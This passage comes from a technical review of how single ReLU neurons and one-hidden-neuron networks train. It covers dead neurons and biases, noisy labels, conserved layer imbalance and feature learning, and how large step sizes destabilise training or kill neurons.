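where L(0) is the loss of a neuron that always outputs zero. If no input activates both student and teacher, the last term vanishes and the loss is at least L(0). So a student whose loss is below L(0) must overlap with the teacher. Small enough steps keep lowering the loss, so the overlap persists and w converges to u. Short starting weights help here, because the middle term shrinks with the square of ‖w‖ and the last term only in proportion to ‖w‖. In the earlier table of two students at 90 degrees, the zero neuron's loss is 0.25. The short student starts at 0.24 and the theorem covers it at once, while the long one, at 0.34, has to improve first. With small random starts, this argument raises the success probability from about one half to exponentially close to 1, without spherical symmetry. The one half came from the earlier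 proof and not from the training itself.

### What a bias changes

A bias is equivalent to an extra weight on an input that always equals 1. The extended inputs (x, 1) are never symmetric, since the last coordinate never changes sign, and they have no spread in that coordinate. The guarantees above therefore don't apply.

A neuron with a negative bias has its boundary at a distance −b/‖w‖ from the origin. If every input lies within a distance r of the origin, the neuron is dead once −b/‖w‖ reaches r, even on symmetric data. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for inputs spread over such a region, the only points with zero gradient are these dead neurons and the teacher itself, leaving aside the origin, where the gradient depends on a convention. Every dead neuron has loss L(0). These bad stationary points fill a cone in the space of weights, and a random start can land inside it, whereas without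 a bias the only bad stationary point is the origin, which a random start never hits.

Their simplest example of failure is a neuron that starts out dead. Suppose the weights and bias are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the inputs come from a ball of small radius ε. Then w·x is at most ε√d, so any bias below −ε√d makes the neuron output zero on every input. This happens with probability close to one half, and training then never changes the weights. Starting the bias at zero, which is common practice, avoids the problem.

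Even if each neuron has only a small chance of dying, a wide enough network will probably have some dead neurons. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer, independent random starts and a target that no such network can match exactly. As the layer grows, the probability that training fails to reach the lowest possible loss goes to 1, because a network at that loss, or close enough to it, has no dead neurons. The result holds for plain stochastic gradient descent and for Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. It doesn't show that training fails in practice, since, as Jentzen and Riekert point out, the loss could still end up very near the lowest value.

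Starting with zero bias is not always enough. In another example from Vardi and colleagues, the inputs fill a ball and the teacher's bias is so negative that only inputs in a thin cap at the edge have nonzero labels. A student with zero bias and a random direction has about an even chance of being inactive on the whole cap. If it is, every input that activates it has label zero, so its gradient contains no information about where the cap is. Training then only shrinks its output, and it never learns to match the teacher. For evenly spread inputs this hardly matters, because the cap is so small that outputting zero is nearly optimal. But if half of the inputs fall in the cap, the loss after this failure grows without limit as the ball gets larger.

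Vardi and colleagues also prove that gradient descent succeeds with probability exponentially close to 1 if the inputs satisfy the spread condition, the student starts with zero bias and short weights in a random direction, and the teacher's boundary isn't too far out. When the teacher's bias is negative, the limit is about α/10. That limit is right up to a constant factor, since beyond about 2α gradient flow can end at a dead neuron. Gaussian inputs have no outer edge, so no neuron is strictly dead on them, but far out the gradient becomes exponentially small, which on a computer with limited precision is much the same as being dead.

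### Noisy labels

So far the teacher has supplied perfect labels. Frei and colleagues add a random error with mean zero to each label and train a neuron without bias on n examples. They prove that after about √n steps, gradient descent reaches a loss within a constant times 1/√n of OPT, the loss of the best available neuron, ignoring logarithmic factors. OPT is now positive because no neuron can predict the errors. The inputs must be bounded and satisfy the spread condition. Training starts at w = 0, with the ReLU's slope at zero taken to be 1.

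The proof works because the label errors cancel more completely in the gradient as n grows. If the labels can depend on the inputs in any way, the errors may line up with the inputs and stop cancelling. Frei and colleagues then prove only a bound of a constant times √OPT, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. When OPT is 0.0001, √OPT is 0.01, a hundred times larger. They don't know whether the square root reflects a weakness of gradient descent or only of their proof. For strictly increasing activations, they prove a bound of a constant times OPT.

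Part of the weakness is real, at least when the neuron has a bias. Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, prove that when the best neuron has an arbitrary bias, no efficient method that learns only from correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs can always get within a constant factor of OPT. Many forms of gradient descent on the squared loss belong to this class. These methods can fail when the bias is very negative, so that the neuron is active only on rare inputs. Tiny errors in the many other labels add almost nothing to the squared loss, because squaring makes them smaller still, but they affect the correlations in direct proportion to their size. They can therefore outweigh the teacher's signal and turn w the wrong way. Guo and Vijayaraghavan also give an efficient algorithm that does reach a constant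 factor. It finds a rough direction from the examples with large labels and then refines it with a reweighted form of gradient descent.

### Liu's experiments and the two plateaus

The theorems above concern the single neuron. Liu ran experiments in 2026 with a second layer, on the network

f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b) + c

with one input x between −1 and 1 and an output bias c. The teacher is max(0, x), so w = v = 1 and b = c = 0 fit it exactly. The student starts with the correct w and v, and Liu varies the two biases and the learning rate. Training uses Adam and the mean squared error, without the factor ½.

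| Starting b | Starting c | Learning rate | Final state of the neuron | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Always active | About 0.02 |
| Below −1 | 0 | 0.01 | Dead | About 0.1 |
| 0 | −1.1 | 0.01 | Partly active | 0 |
| 0 | −1.2 | 0.01 | Always active | About 0.02 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.2 | Partly active | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.4 | Dead | About 0.1 |

Every failure ends at one of two losses, and a short calculation gives both. An always-active neuron makes the whole network a straight line, mx + k. The target max(0, x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the error is (m − ½)x + (k − |x|/2). Averaged over the interval, the cross term vanishes, because x changes sign between the two halves and |x| doesn't. The average of x² is 1/3, which leaves

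loss = (m − ½)²/3 + average of (k − |x|/2)²

The best line has m = ½ and k = ¼, the average of |x|/2. Its error is the variance of |x|/2, which is 1/48, or about 0.021. A dead neuron leaves only the constant c, so m = 0. The best constant is again ¼, and the error rises by (½)²/3 = 4/48 to 5/48, or about 0.104.

The upper plateau is permanent because the neuron is dead. The lower one has a different cause, since an always-active neuron can receive gradients. On the best line, the error is ¼ − |x|/2. Its average is zero, and so is the average of its product with x. The gradients for w, b, v and c are combinations of these two averages, so all four are zero. As long as the boundary lies outside the interval, small parameter changes only produce other straight lines, which fit no better.

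This trap depends on the target. Cheridito and colleagues classified all the stationary points for a straight-line target, again with one input, and found that only dead neurons cause bad local minima, however many hidden neurons the network has. Always-active neurons don't cause them here because the target is itself a straight line. With the leaky ReLU, the bad minima disappear.

The runs with c = −1.1 and c = −1.2 matter most for layer-wise analysis. At the start, w, b and v already equal the teacher's values, and only c is wrong. If c trained alone, the loss would be c² and would fall straight to zero. In joint training, every output starts too low by the same amount, and all four parameters rise because raising any of them helps. Plain gradient descent would at first move b half as fast as c, and w and v a quarter as fast. Adam scales each step by the recent size of that parameter's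 gradient, so at first all four rise at the same speed, and changes to the hidden neuron make much of the correction that only c needed.

The neuron's boundary is at −b/w, so it moves left from 0 as b grows. Soon the slope vw is too steep and the outputs near x = 1 are too high, which pulls w back down. The outputs to the left of zero are still too low, so each input there that the boundary passes becomes active and pushes b up further. The rising b and falling w both move the boundary left. When c starts at −1.1, the output bias corrects itself before the boundary reaches −1. When c starts at −1.2, the boundary passes −1 first, and the neuron becomes always active and settles on the best line. An error in the second layer has then pushed a correct first layer out of its useful state, and examining only the first layer at the start would not have revealed the problem.

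Liu finds that raising the target function's bias instead has the same effect. Adding a constant to the target gives the same errors as subtracting that constant from c, so this result isn't independent evidence.

The learning-rate failure has a different mechanism. Adam's first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate. With c = −1, the output at x = 1 starts at 0, and the label is 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises the output to 0.88. At 0.4, it gives w = v = 1.4, b = 0.4 and c = −0.6, and the output jumps to 1.92. The gradients for w, b and v then reverse, and Adam's momentum from earlier steps carries all three below the values that would fit. With Adam's usual settings, the updates move the boundary out of the interval on the right within about twenty steps, which kills the neuron. A single overshoot early in training can cause this, unlike the instability that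 sets in near a minimum when steps are too large.

These experiments give only limited support for general claims, because they use one input, one teacher, one optimiser and a student that starts with the correct w and v, and Liu reports a single outcome for each setting. The values −1.2 and 0.4 are specific to this setup, and another optimiser would probably change them. The claims about the plateaus are better supported, because the plateaus follow from the target and the inputs alone.

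Liu also tried the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that computes z/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss eventually reached zero to machine precision, but training spent very long periods near saddle points, where the gradient is almost zero even though lower losses are nearby. The teacher was presumably a SiLU neuron too, since no SiLU neuron with finite weights can copy a ReLU exactly. For very negative z, the SiLU's slope is tiny but not zero, so a neuron with almost no output can still recover slowly. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem for strictly increasing activations doesn't cover the SiLU, which falls slightly below zero before it rises.

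Liu also suggests keeping the ReLU and writing its input as w(x + b′). The boundary is then at −b′ regardless of w, so a penalty on b′ could keep it within the range of the data. Liu has not reported a test of this.

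## How two layers with one neuron train together

In the one-hidden-neuron network, v and w each determine how fast the other changes, so their equations are coupled. Gradient flow keeps the layer imbalance fixed, which reduces these equations to almost the same form as the single neuron's.

### Why the layer imbalance never changes

One vector drives both layers:

G = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ, summing only over examples with w·xᵢ > 0

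Here eᵢ is the error on example i, as before. On these examples max(0, w·xᵢ) is just w·xᵢ, so the training equations become

dv/dt = −w·G and dw/dt = −vG

The squared sizes of the two layers then change at the rates

d(v²)/dt = 2v · dv/dt = −2v(w·G)

d(‖w‖²)/dt = 2w · dw/dt = −2v(w·G)

Because v² and ‖w‖² change at equal rates, δ = v² − ‖w‖² keeps its starting value throughout training. Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for every hidden neuron in a deep network, the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared length of the outgoing weights stays constant. Their difference has the opposite sign to δ. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the errors, so it holds for any differentiable loss. It requires only that the activation's output equal its slope times its input, which is true of the ReLU, the leaky ReLU and a linear unit. A bias counts as one more incoming weight.

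The rescaling symmetry also explains why gradient flow conserves δ. Multiplying w by c and dividing v by c moves the weights along a curve of constant loss, and the gradient is always perpendicular to such a curve. At every point, the curve runs in the direction in which δ changes fastest. Gradient flow doesn't move in that direction, so δ stays constant.

Training conserves the difference between the layers' squared sizes, not their ratio, although Du and colleagues call the effect automatic balancing. In one experiment, they trained a three-layer ReLU network with small steps, initializing every weight with variance 0.0001. The first weight matrix had ten times as many entries as the second, so its squared size started at about 10, compared with about 1. After 10,000 steps, the squared sizes were 55.5 and 45.7. The difference had hardly changed, from about 9 to about 10, while the ratio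 had fallen from about 10 to 1.2, only because both layers had grown.

A penalty on the weights breaks the conservation of the imbalance. Wang shows that under weight decay, a common penalty equal to ½λ(v² + ‖w‖²) with strength λ, the imbalance shrinks as e^(−2λt) and never changes sign. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, proposes a penalty on the squared logarithm of ‖w‖/|v|, which pulls the layers towards balance without directly changing the function. Terin proposes it because training may otherwise drift towards very uneven layers. Under plain gradient flow, that can happen only if the coefficient q shrinks, because q and δ together determine ‖w‖/|v|.

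### The equations for the coefficient and the direction

The coefficient q = v‖w‖ and the direction of w fix the function, so the useful equations are those for q and the direction. Write ŵ for w rescaled to length 1, B for the component of G along ŵ, and G⊥ for what remains of G at right angles to it. The length of w changes at the rate −vB and v changes at the rate −‖w‖B, so the product rule gives

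dq/dt = −(v² + ‖w‖²) B

The sideways part of dw/dt is −vG⊥, and dividing it by the length of w gives the rate of turning:

dŵ/dt = −(v/‖w‖) G⊥

The layers still appear separately in these two speed factors, but q and δ are enough to compute both. The square of v² + ‖w‖² equals the square of v² − ‖w‖² plus 4v²‖w‖², so

v² + ‖w‖² = √(δ² + 4q²)

v/‖w‖ = (√(δ² + 4q²) + δ) / 2q

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues derived these equations in *Get rich quick* (2024), allowing each layer its own learning rate. Wang uses equal rates and proves that the change of variables loses no information as long as w isn't zero. The errors depend only on the function, so the starting function and δ determine the rest of training. In the earlier example of a neuron rescaled with c = 2, both networks had q = 10, but δ was −21 in the original and −99 after rescaling. The factor v² + ‖w‖² was 29 in the original and 101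 after rescaling, so the rescaled network's output moved about three and a half times as far in one step.

The sign of δ does not affect the speed of the coefficient, since δ enters √(δ² + 4q²) only through its square. It does have a large effect on turning, because changing δ from +D to −D swaps the sizes of v and ‖w‖ and so inverts the ratio v/‖w‖.

Wang also splits the rate at which the loss falls into two parts:

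−dL/dt = (v² + ‖w‖²) B² + v² ‖G⊥‖²

The first part comes from adjusting the coefficient and the second from turning. For a given function and given errors, a very negative δ leaves v close to zero, and nearly all the progress comes from adjusting the coefficient.

For Gaussian inputs and a teacher of length 1 at an angle θ from the student, the averages worked out for the single neuron carry over:

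dq/dt = ½ (v² + ‖w‖²) (g(θ) − q)

dθ/dt = −(v/‖w‖) (π − θ) sin θ / 2π

The target g(θ) is the same as for the single neuron, but there it was the best length at a given angle and here it is the best coefficient. Training v therefore changes only how fast the student responds to the target and to the push towards the teacher, and leaves both unchanged. Wang proves that the student reaches the teacher for every value of δ if q starts positive and the starting angle is strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

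### Three students that start as the same function

For a student at 90 degrees to the teacher with q = 0.1, (π − θ) sin θ / 2π is ¼ and the target g is 0.318. The table gives three ways of dividing q between the layers and the resulting speeds.

| | δ = 0 | δ = +1 | δ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight v | 0.316 | 1.005 | 0.0995 |
| Length of w | 0.316 | 0.0995 | 1.005 |
| v² + ‖w‖² | 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
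| v/‖w‖ | 1 | 10.1 | 0.099 |
| Initial turning rate (radians per unit of time) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Initial growth rate of q | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

All three networks compute the same output for every input, so they all have a loss of 0.24. The coefficients of the students with δ = +1 and δ = −1 grow at exactly the same rate, but the student with δ = +1 turns about a hundred times as fast. The balanced student turns at an intermediate speed, and its coefficient grows the slowest because both its layers are small. Solving the equations numerically gives the rest of the training trajectory.

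| Time | δ = 0: angle, q, loss | δ = +1: angle, q, loss | δ = −1: angle, q, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90°, 0.10, 0.24 | 90°, 0.10, 0.24 | 90°, 0.10, 0.24 |
| 2 | 58°, 0.19, 0.20 | 6°, 0.71, 0.02 | 85°, 0.26, 0.22 |
| 5 | 19°, 0.67, 0.04 | under 1°, 0.99, under 0.001 | 70°, 0.42, 0.19 |
| 10 | 2°, 0.99, under 0.001 | 0°, 1.00, under 0.001 | 34°, 0.77, 0.07 |

At time 2 the student with δ = −1 has a larger coefficient than the balanced one but also a higher loss. Its coefficient has quickly grown towards the best value for a direction that is still almost entirely wrong. Further growth then depends on θ falling, since a larger q would raise the loss at the current θ.

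In the balanced case, where δ = 0, a positive v means that v/‖w‖ is always 1. The angle equation then no longer contains q, so the student rotates toward the teacher on the same schedule whatever its size. The coefficient obeys dq/dt = q(g(θ) − q), so a small student grows slowly at first and then faster. If a balanced network starts with very small weights, the student therefore rotates toward the teacher while its output is still close to zero, and then its output grows.

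### What freezing the output weight selects

The short single neuron from the earlier table, with v frozen at 1, starts as the same function as the three students. Its coefficient equals its length, which initially grew at 0.109 while the neuron turned at 2.5 radians per unit of time. Both rates almost match those of the student with δ = +1, whose output weight starts at 1.005. The student with δ = −1 grows at nearly the same rate but turns a hundred times more slowly. The balanced student both grows and turns more slowly than the single neuron.

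The match doesn't last. In joint training with δ = +1, v rises from 1.005 to 1.27 as ‖w‖ grows from 0.0995 to 0.79. Near the end, the error in q decays like e^(−1.12t) and the angle like e^(−0.81t), whereas both decay like e^(−0.5t) when v is frozen. At time 2, the student with v frozen has a coefficient of 0.61, while the jointly trained student has 0.71.

A larger positive imbalance brings the two models closer together. If δ = +D and D is large, v stays near √D during training, because fitting the teacher takes only small changes in w, which hardly affect v. Wang proves that, as D grows, the path of this network approaches the solution of the frozen neuron's equations, followed D times as fast. Over any fixed interval of the rescaled time, the gap between the two shrinks like 1/D². Freezing v "for simplicity" therefore amounts to choosing the limit of extreme positive imbalance, where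 the direction moves fastest, although this choice can't be seen from the frozen model alone.

Freezing w corresponds to the opposite regime, δ = −D. Wang shows that in this regime, on the fast time scale, the direction stays at its starting value while q converges exponentially to g(θ₀), the best coefficient for that direction. A model with a frozen first layer gives the same result, but it is correct only for the beginning of training. When both layers train, the student's direction then turns over times of order D, and the student eventually fits the teacher.

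Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, use the freedom to rescale weights to improve training. For a network with one hidden neuron and a bias, they take gradient descent on the products of the output weight v and each of the incoming weights w as the ideal, and rescale the starting weights so that ordinary training follows it more closely. When v is positive, training these products directly is the same as training a single neuron with weights vw. In tests from three starting points, the rescaled networks converged faster than the originals. Lebeurrier and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, rather than prove, that the single neuron's path is the best one to imitate.

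### How large the difference can become

Wang's theorem compares students with imbalances +D and −D that start as the same function. It measures the time each takes to bring the cosine of its angle to the teacher within ε of 1. For large D, this time is

- of order (1/D) · log(1/ε) with imbalance +D
- of order D · log(1/ε) with imbalance −D

The ratio of the two times is of order D², however strict the required accuracy. The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants that depend on the starting coefficient, the starting angle and the teacher's coefficient.

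With q positive and D large, v/‖w‖ is close to D/q for imbalance +D and close to q/D for imbalance −D. During training, q stays between fixed positive limits for the same reason as the single neuron's length. The remaining factors in the angle equation don't depend on δ. The student with imbalance +D therefore turns at a speed of order D, and the student with imbalance −D at a speed of order 1/D, all the way to the teacher.

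The constants can be loose. For the student at 90 degrees with q = 0.1, Wang's explicit bounds put the ratio between D²/2 and 800D² for any D of at least 1. In the numerical solution, the student with δ = +1 passes 34 degrees at time 0.5 and the student with δ = −1 passes it at time 10, a ratio of about 20. The limiting equations for large imbalance give a ratio of roughly 1,300 at D = 10. Wang's simulations of a single student also show the ratio growing with the square of D.

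Comparing +D with −D is fairer than comparing either with a balanced network. A large imbalance of either sign speeds up the coefficient, and this accounts for part of the apparent gain over δ = 0. With imbalances +D and −D, the speed factors are equal whenever the coefficients are equal, so this speedup can't explain the difference in alignment time.

The students also follow different paths. Wang proves that, for every D above zero, slowing down or speeding up one student cannot make it match the other over any stretch of training. In the example, when each of the three students reaches 34 degrees, its coefficient is 0.23 with δ = +1, 0.40 with δ = 0 and 0.77 with δ = −1. The paths differ because changing the sign of δ changes the speed of the angle but not that of the coefficient, which changes the slope of the path. The slopes agree only where q equals its target g(θ) and the coefficient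 is momentarily still, and even there the two paths immediately diverge.

Two networks can start and end as the same function but have different errors at every moment in between, and no adjustment of the training time makes them match. This difference matters to anyone who stops training early.

### The sign of the output weight

Wang's theorem assumes that q, and therefore v, starts positive. If v starts negative and δ ≥ 0, conservation of δ keeps v negative, so the student can't fit a teacher with positive outputs. When δ is positive, v² = δ + ‖w‖² is always at least δ, so v can't pass through zero. When δ is zero, v can reach zero only where w is also zero, and gradient flow can't cross that point because both layers stop moving there.

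With δ below zero, ‖w‖² is always at least |δ|, so v can cross zero, and the equations show that it does for Gaussian inputs. While v is negative, the coefficient rises towards its positive target and the student turns away from the teacher. The student turns only a limited amount, because its turning speed shrinks with q, which approaches zero exponentially fast. Once v is positive, the student turns back and learns as usual. The only exception is a student that starts pointing exactly opposite to the teacher and so has a target coefficient of zero.

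Positive imbalance thus speeds up alignment but also prevents v from changing sign. If that sign is random, half of the starts with δ ≥ 0 fail on a single-neuron teacher. Kunin and colleagues find that v also keeps its sign in a network without the ReLU, x ↦ v(w·x), but there it does no harm. If v is negative, w can turn to point away from the teacher, and the product vw is still correct. A ReLU neuron that did this would be active on the wrong half of the inputs. Freezing v at 1 hides the problem because it sets the correct sign in advance.

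### Why imbalance speeds up feature learning only with a nonlinearity

Kunin and colleagues ask when a network learns *features*, meaning that training changes what its hidden neurons respond to. They start with the linear network x ↦ v(w·x), on inputs spread equally in all directions. Its equations have the same two speed factors as the ReLU network's:

dq/dt = (v² + ‖w‖²) (cos θ − q)

dθ/dt = −(v/‖w‖) sin θ

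Positive imbalance speeds up turning here too, but Kunin and colleagues conclude that it makes the linear network learn fewer features. They reach this conclusion because of how they measure feature learning.

Their measure is the *neural tangent kernel*, a table with one entry for each pair of training examples. The entry for examples i and j gives how strongly a small training step on example j changes the output on example i. For the linear network it is

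Kᵢⱼ = v² (xᵢ·xⱼ) + (w·xᵢ)(w·xⱼ)

The v² term comes from training w, and the other term comes from training v. Theorists call the training *lazy* if the table stays constant and *rich* if it changes substantially. In lazy training, the network's outputs evolve as those of a linear model with fixed features would.

With a large positive δ, the v² term dominates the table and v² stays close to δ, so the entries are approximately δ(xᵢ·xⱼ) whatever the direction of w. The input weights may turn quickly, but their direction has almost no influence on how the network responds to further training, and the product vw follows the path of ordinary linear regression. In a balanced linear network, the two terms are comparable and both change as v and w grow and w turns, so rapid feature learning in linear networks requires balance.

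With a ReLU, the table entry for a pair of examples keeps the same formula if the neuron is active on both, and is zero otherwise. When δ is large and positive, the formula still stays constant, but w turns fast, which quickly switches entries on and off. A ReLU neuron that turns through 90 degrees becomes inactive on half of the Gaussian inputs it used to respond to and active on as many new ones. This switching is why imbalance in favour of the output weight accelerates feature learning in ReLU networks, although it suppresses it in linear ones.

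The neuron can change a lot even when the weights hardly move. Suppose that δ = +100 and the student again starts at 90 degrees with q = 0.1. Its output weight stays at about 10, and w only has to change from a vector of length 0.01 to one of length 0.1. With δ = −100, w has a length of about 10 and must turn through a right angle, so it ends about 14 units from where it started. Both networks start and finish as the same functions. Distance travelled by the weights, a popular layer-wise measure of learning, is misleading here because it would make the second network seem to have learned far more, although the first turned its neuron just as far and much sooner.

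When δ is very negative, the ReLU network is lazy at first, since w is too long to turn quickly and only v adjusts. A single neuron at the wrong angle can't fit the data without turning, so errors remain and slowly turn it, in what Kunin and colleagues call a delayed rich phase. A wide network may be able to fit the data by combining its neurons as they stand. Kunin and colleagues trained students with 50 hidden neurons on 20 examples labelled by a three-neuron teacher. From a small initial output, students with δ = +1 for every neuron aligned closely with the teacher's directions, while students with δ = −1 showed no alignment after a million steps. The one-neuron model correctly predicts the slow turning but can't predict that it will stop, because that requires other neurons to remove the error.

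Kunin and colleagues also show that learning rates, like initial weights, can create imbalance between the layers. If v has learning rate η_v and w has learning rate η_w, gradient flow conserves η_w v² − η_v ‖w‖², which takes the role of δ. Raising the learning rate of w therefore has much the same effect as starting with a larger v and a shorter w. The effect of one layer's learning rate, like that of its initial weights, depends on the other layer.

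The theory is exact for one hidden layer under gradient flow, given the errors. Kunin and colleagues found similar effects of imbalance in experiments with deeper networks, but their equations are hard to extend to these networks because the neurons active in one layer affect the inputs to every later layer.

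## What finite steps change

Real gradient descent moves the weights in finite steps, and each layer's step uses a gradient calculated before the other layer moved. This hardly matters when the steps are small. With larger steps, training both layers together can be unstable even if training either one alone would be stable. The layer imbalance δ also drifts, and a single step can move a live neuron into the dead region.

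All of this already happens with a single input of 1 and a label of 1, where v and w are both numbers and the loss is

L = ½(v·max(0, w) − 1)²

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyses this model as part of a series of exactly solvable ones. While w is positive, the error is r = vw − 1, and a step of size η replaces

v by v − ηrw and w by w − ηrv

If w is zero or negative, the neuron is dead and neither weight moves again.

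### Stable apart, unstable together

Multiplying the new v by the new w gives the error after one step:

new r = r · [1 − η(v² + w²) + η²r(1 + r)]

Near a perfect fit r is tiny and the last term hardly counts, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(v² + w²). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2/(v² + w²)

The sum v² + w², which many papers call the sharpness, is the second derivative of the loss at the minimum in the direction where the loss curves most. Along the curve vw = 1 the loss is flat, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Under gradient flow, the sum set how fast the coefficient q changed, and a larger value only made learning faster. With finite steps, it also limits how large the steps can be.

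The factor is 1 − ηw² if w is frozen and 1 − ηv² if v is frozen. The table gives the factors near v = w = 1.

| Step size | Only v trains | Only w trains | Both train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each layer trained alone is stable up to a step size of 2, but the two trained together are stable only up to 1. The per-layer limits are correct, but they do not guarantee that joint training is stable at every step size below 2. Starting from v = w = 1.01 with a step size of 1.5, joint training gives outputs of 1.02, 0.96, 1.08, 0.84, 1.30 and 0.40. With either layer frozen at 1, the error would halve at every step.

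This happens because both layers correct the same error. At a step size of 1, either layer alone would remove the whole error in one step. Training both subtracts the error twice, which leaves an error of the same size with the opposite sign.

For other minima, the step-size limits are 2/w² for v alone and 2/v² for w alone, and their reciprocals add up to the reciprocal of the joint limit. The smaller per-layer limit is therefore at most twice the joint limit, and exactly twice when the layers are balanced. At v = 4 and w = ¼, the per-layer limits are 32 and 0.125, and the joint limit is 0.1245, so w alone gives nearly the right limit. The error can grow with depth. For a balanced chain of L linear layers fitting the same label, Hofmann's curvature formula gives a joint limit of 2/L, although each layer alone is stable up to 2.

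### The imbalance drifts

Gradient flow conserves δ = v² − w². For a finite step, squaring the two updates and subtracting gives

new δ = (1 − η²r²) · δ

The terms proportional to η cancel, as they do under gradient flow, and a term in η² remains. Here r is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the product vw. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) derives the same rule for any differentiable loss ℓ(vw), with ℓ′(vw) in place of r.

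When training converges smoothly, δ drifts only slightly. For a student with v = 1.005 and w = 0.0995, δ starts at 1 and the output at 0.1. By the end of training, δ falls by a little over 3 per cent with a step size of 0.1, and by about 0.3 per cent with a step size of 0.01. A step size ten times smaller reduces the drift per step by a factor of a hundred but requires ten times as many steps, so the total drift is proportional to η, and δ is nearly conserved when steps are small.

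It fails when the error keeps oscillating. With η = 0.5, the curvature limit is 4. Suppose the neuron starts almost exactly at a minimum with a curvature of 4.2. The error grows and changes sign at every step, and each oscillation reduces δ. The curvature at a minimum with vw = 1 is √(δ² + 4), so it falls too, and the oscillation dies out once the curvature is far enough below 4. Hofmann's approximation gives a final curvature of about 3.8, as far below the limit as it started above. The function is the same at the end as at the start, but δ has fallen from about 3.7 to 3.2.

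Above a step size of 1, no minimum is stable, because the curvature at a minimum is at least 2. The error can then persist indefinitely, and the balancing continues as long as it does. At η = 1.1, a balanced neuron ends up alternating between outputs of about 0.66 and 1.25, and a small imbalance shrinks by 20 per cent every two steps.

Results like these led to a general claim that large steps balance the layers. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) proves a version for products of two vectors, and in one experiment the distance between the vectors falls from about 18 to 0.015. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) finds that gradient descent on a product of two scalars converges to perfect balance when the step size is somewhat above the limit, though it also cites unbalanced orbits at larger steps.

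The claim does not hold for every large step. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) derives, for almost every starting point of the linear model ½(vw − y)², the largest step size at which training still converges. At that step size the outcome is chaotic. Starting points drawn from an arbitrarily small region can lead to minima with any curvature below 2/η, so there is no simple preference for balance. The drift rule allows for this because an error larger than √2/η makes the factor 1 − η²r² less than −1, which increases the size of the imbalance.

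With more than one input, turning also affects δ. With B and G⊥ again the parts of G along w and at right angles to it, the same calculation gives

new δ = (1 − η²B²) · δ − η²v²‖G⊥‖²

The last term always lowers δ. Continuous turning would leave the length of w unchanged, but a step at right angles to w makes it slightly longer, because the new w is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with the old w as one side. A balanced neuron pointing in the wrong direction therefore becomes unbalanced as it turns. Hofmann finds the same competition between balancing and turning in a linear model whose first layer is a vector.

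### When a large step kills the neuron

If v and w start equal, they stay equal while the neuron is active, and their common value s changes by

new s = s · (1 − η(s² − 1))

Hofmann works out how this map behaves as the step size increases. For starts with 0 < s < √(1 + 1/η), the typical behaviour is as follows.

| Step size | Behaviour of the balanced neuron |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Converges to v = w = 1, though above about 0.83 the loss can rise on the way |
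| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to about 1.302 | Repeats cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more values |
| About 1.302 to 1.598 | Mostly chaotic, but the neuron stays active |
| Above 1.598 | Can cross into w < 0 and die |

The last threshold is exactly √27/2 − 1. If s exceeds √(1 + 1/η), the next step makes it negative. Calculus shows that a step from below this value can take s no higher than (2(1 + η)/3) · √((1 + η)/(3η)), which is 2(1 + η)/√27 times √(1 + 1/η). As long as this factor is below 1, s stays below √(1 + 1/η), so the following step cannot make it negative. The factor reaches 1 at η = √27/2 − 1.

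The value 1.598 assumes an input and label of 1 and a loss with the factor ½. For a positive input x and label y, the threshold applies to the product ηxy, so a label of 10 with an input of 1 lowers the largest safe step size to about 0.16. The largest safe step size is always about 1.6 times the joint stability limit of the balanced minimum. Above the threshold, neurons can die, but not immediately. In Hofmann's simulations, typical neurons survived for a while before dying, and they survived longer when the step size was closer to the threshold.

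A neuron that starts outside the stated range can die at much smaller step sizes. For example, with v = w = 2 and η = 0.5, the error is 3 and one step takes both weights to −1. This would be a perfect fit in a linear network, since (−1)(−1) = 1, but the ReLU neuron outputs zero from then on. From this start, the linear network converges for step sizes up to ⅔ according to Liang and Montúfar's formula, whereas the ReLU neuron survives only below ⅓.

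The threshold also assumes balance. For any positive v and w, a step kills the neuron when ηr · (v/w) is at least 1. The positive imbalance that speeds up alignment therefore also makes a neuron easier to kill. With η = 0.1, compare two students that both output 3:

- With v = 4 and w = 0.75, the first step takes w to −0.05, and the neuron is dead.
- With v = 0.75 and w = 4, the first step takes v to −0.05 instead. The output is briefly negative, but w is still 3.85, and training goes on to fit the label.

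The students compute the same function, have equal and opposite imbalances and take steps of the same size. Under gradient flow, both would reach the label. A student's neuron dies only if w changes sign, so the total size of the weights is not enough to predict which neuron will die.

Safe step sizes also depend on the loss. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) use the logistic loss to train two ReLU neurons to separate the point 0 from the points −1 and 1. The neurons have input weights w and −w, a shared bias, fixed output weights and a trainable output bias. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the neurons' boundaries lie between −1 and 1, they stay there, and both neurons stay alive, as long as each step size is at most |w|/2. Larger weights therefore permit larger steps, the reverse of what happens with the squared loss. This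 is because the logistic loss has a bounded slope, so a large output cannot produce a huge correction. A schedule that keeps the step size proportional to |w| can even let the step size grow without limit.

### When large steps help

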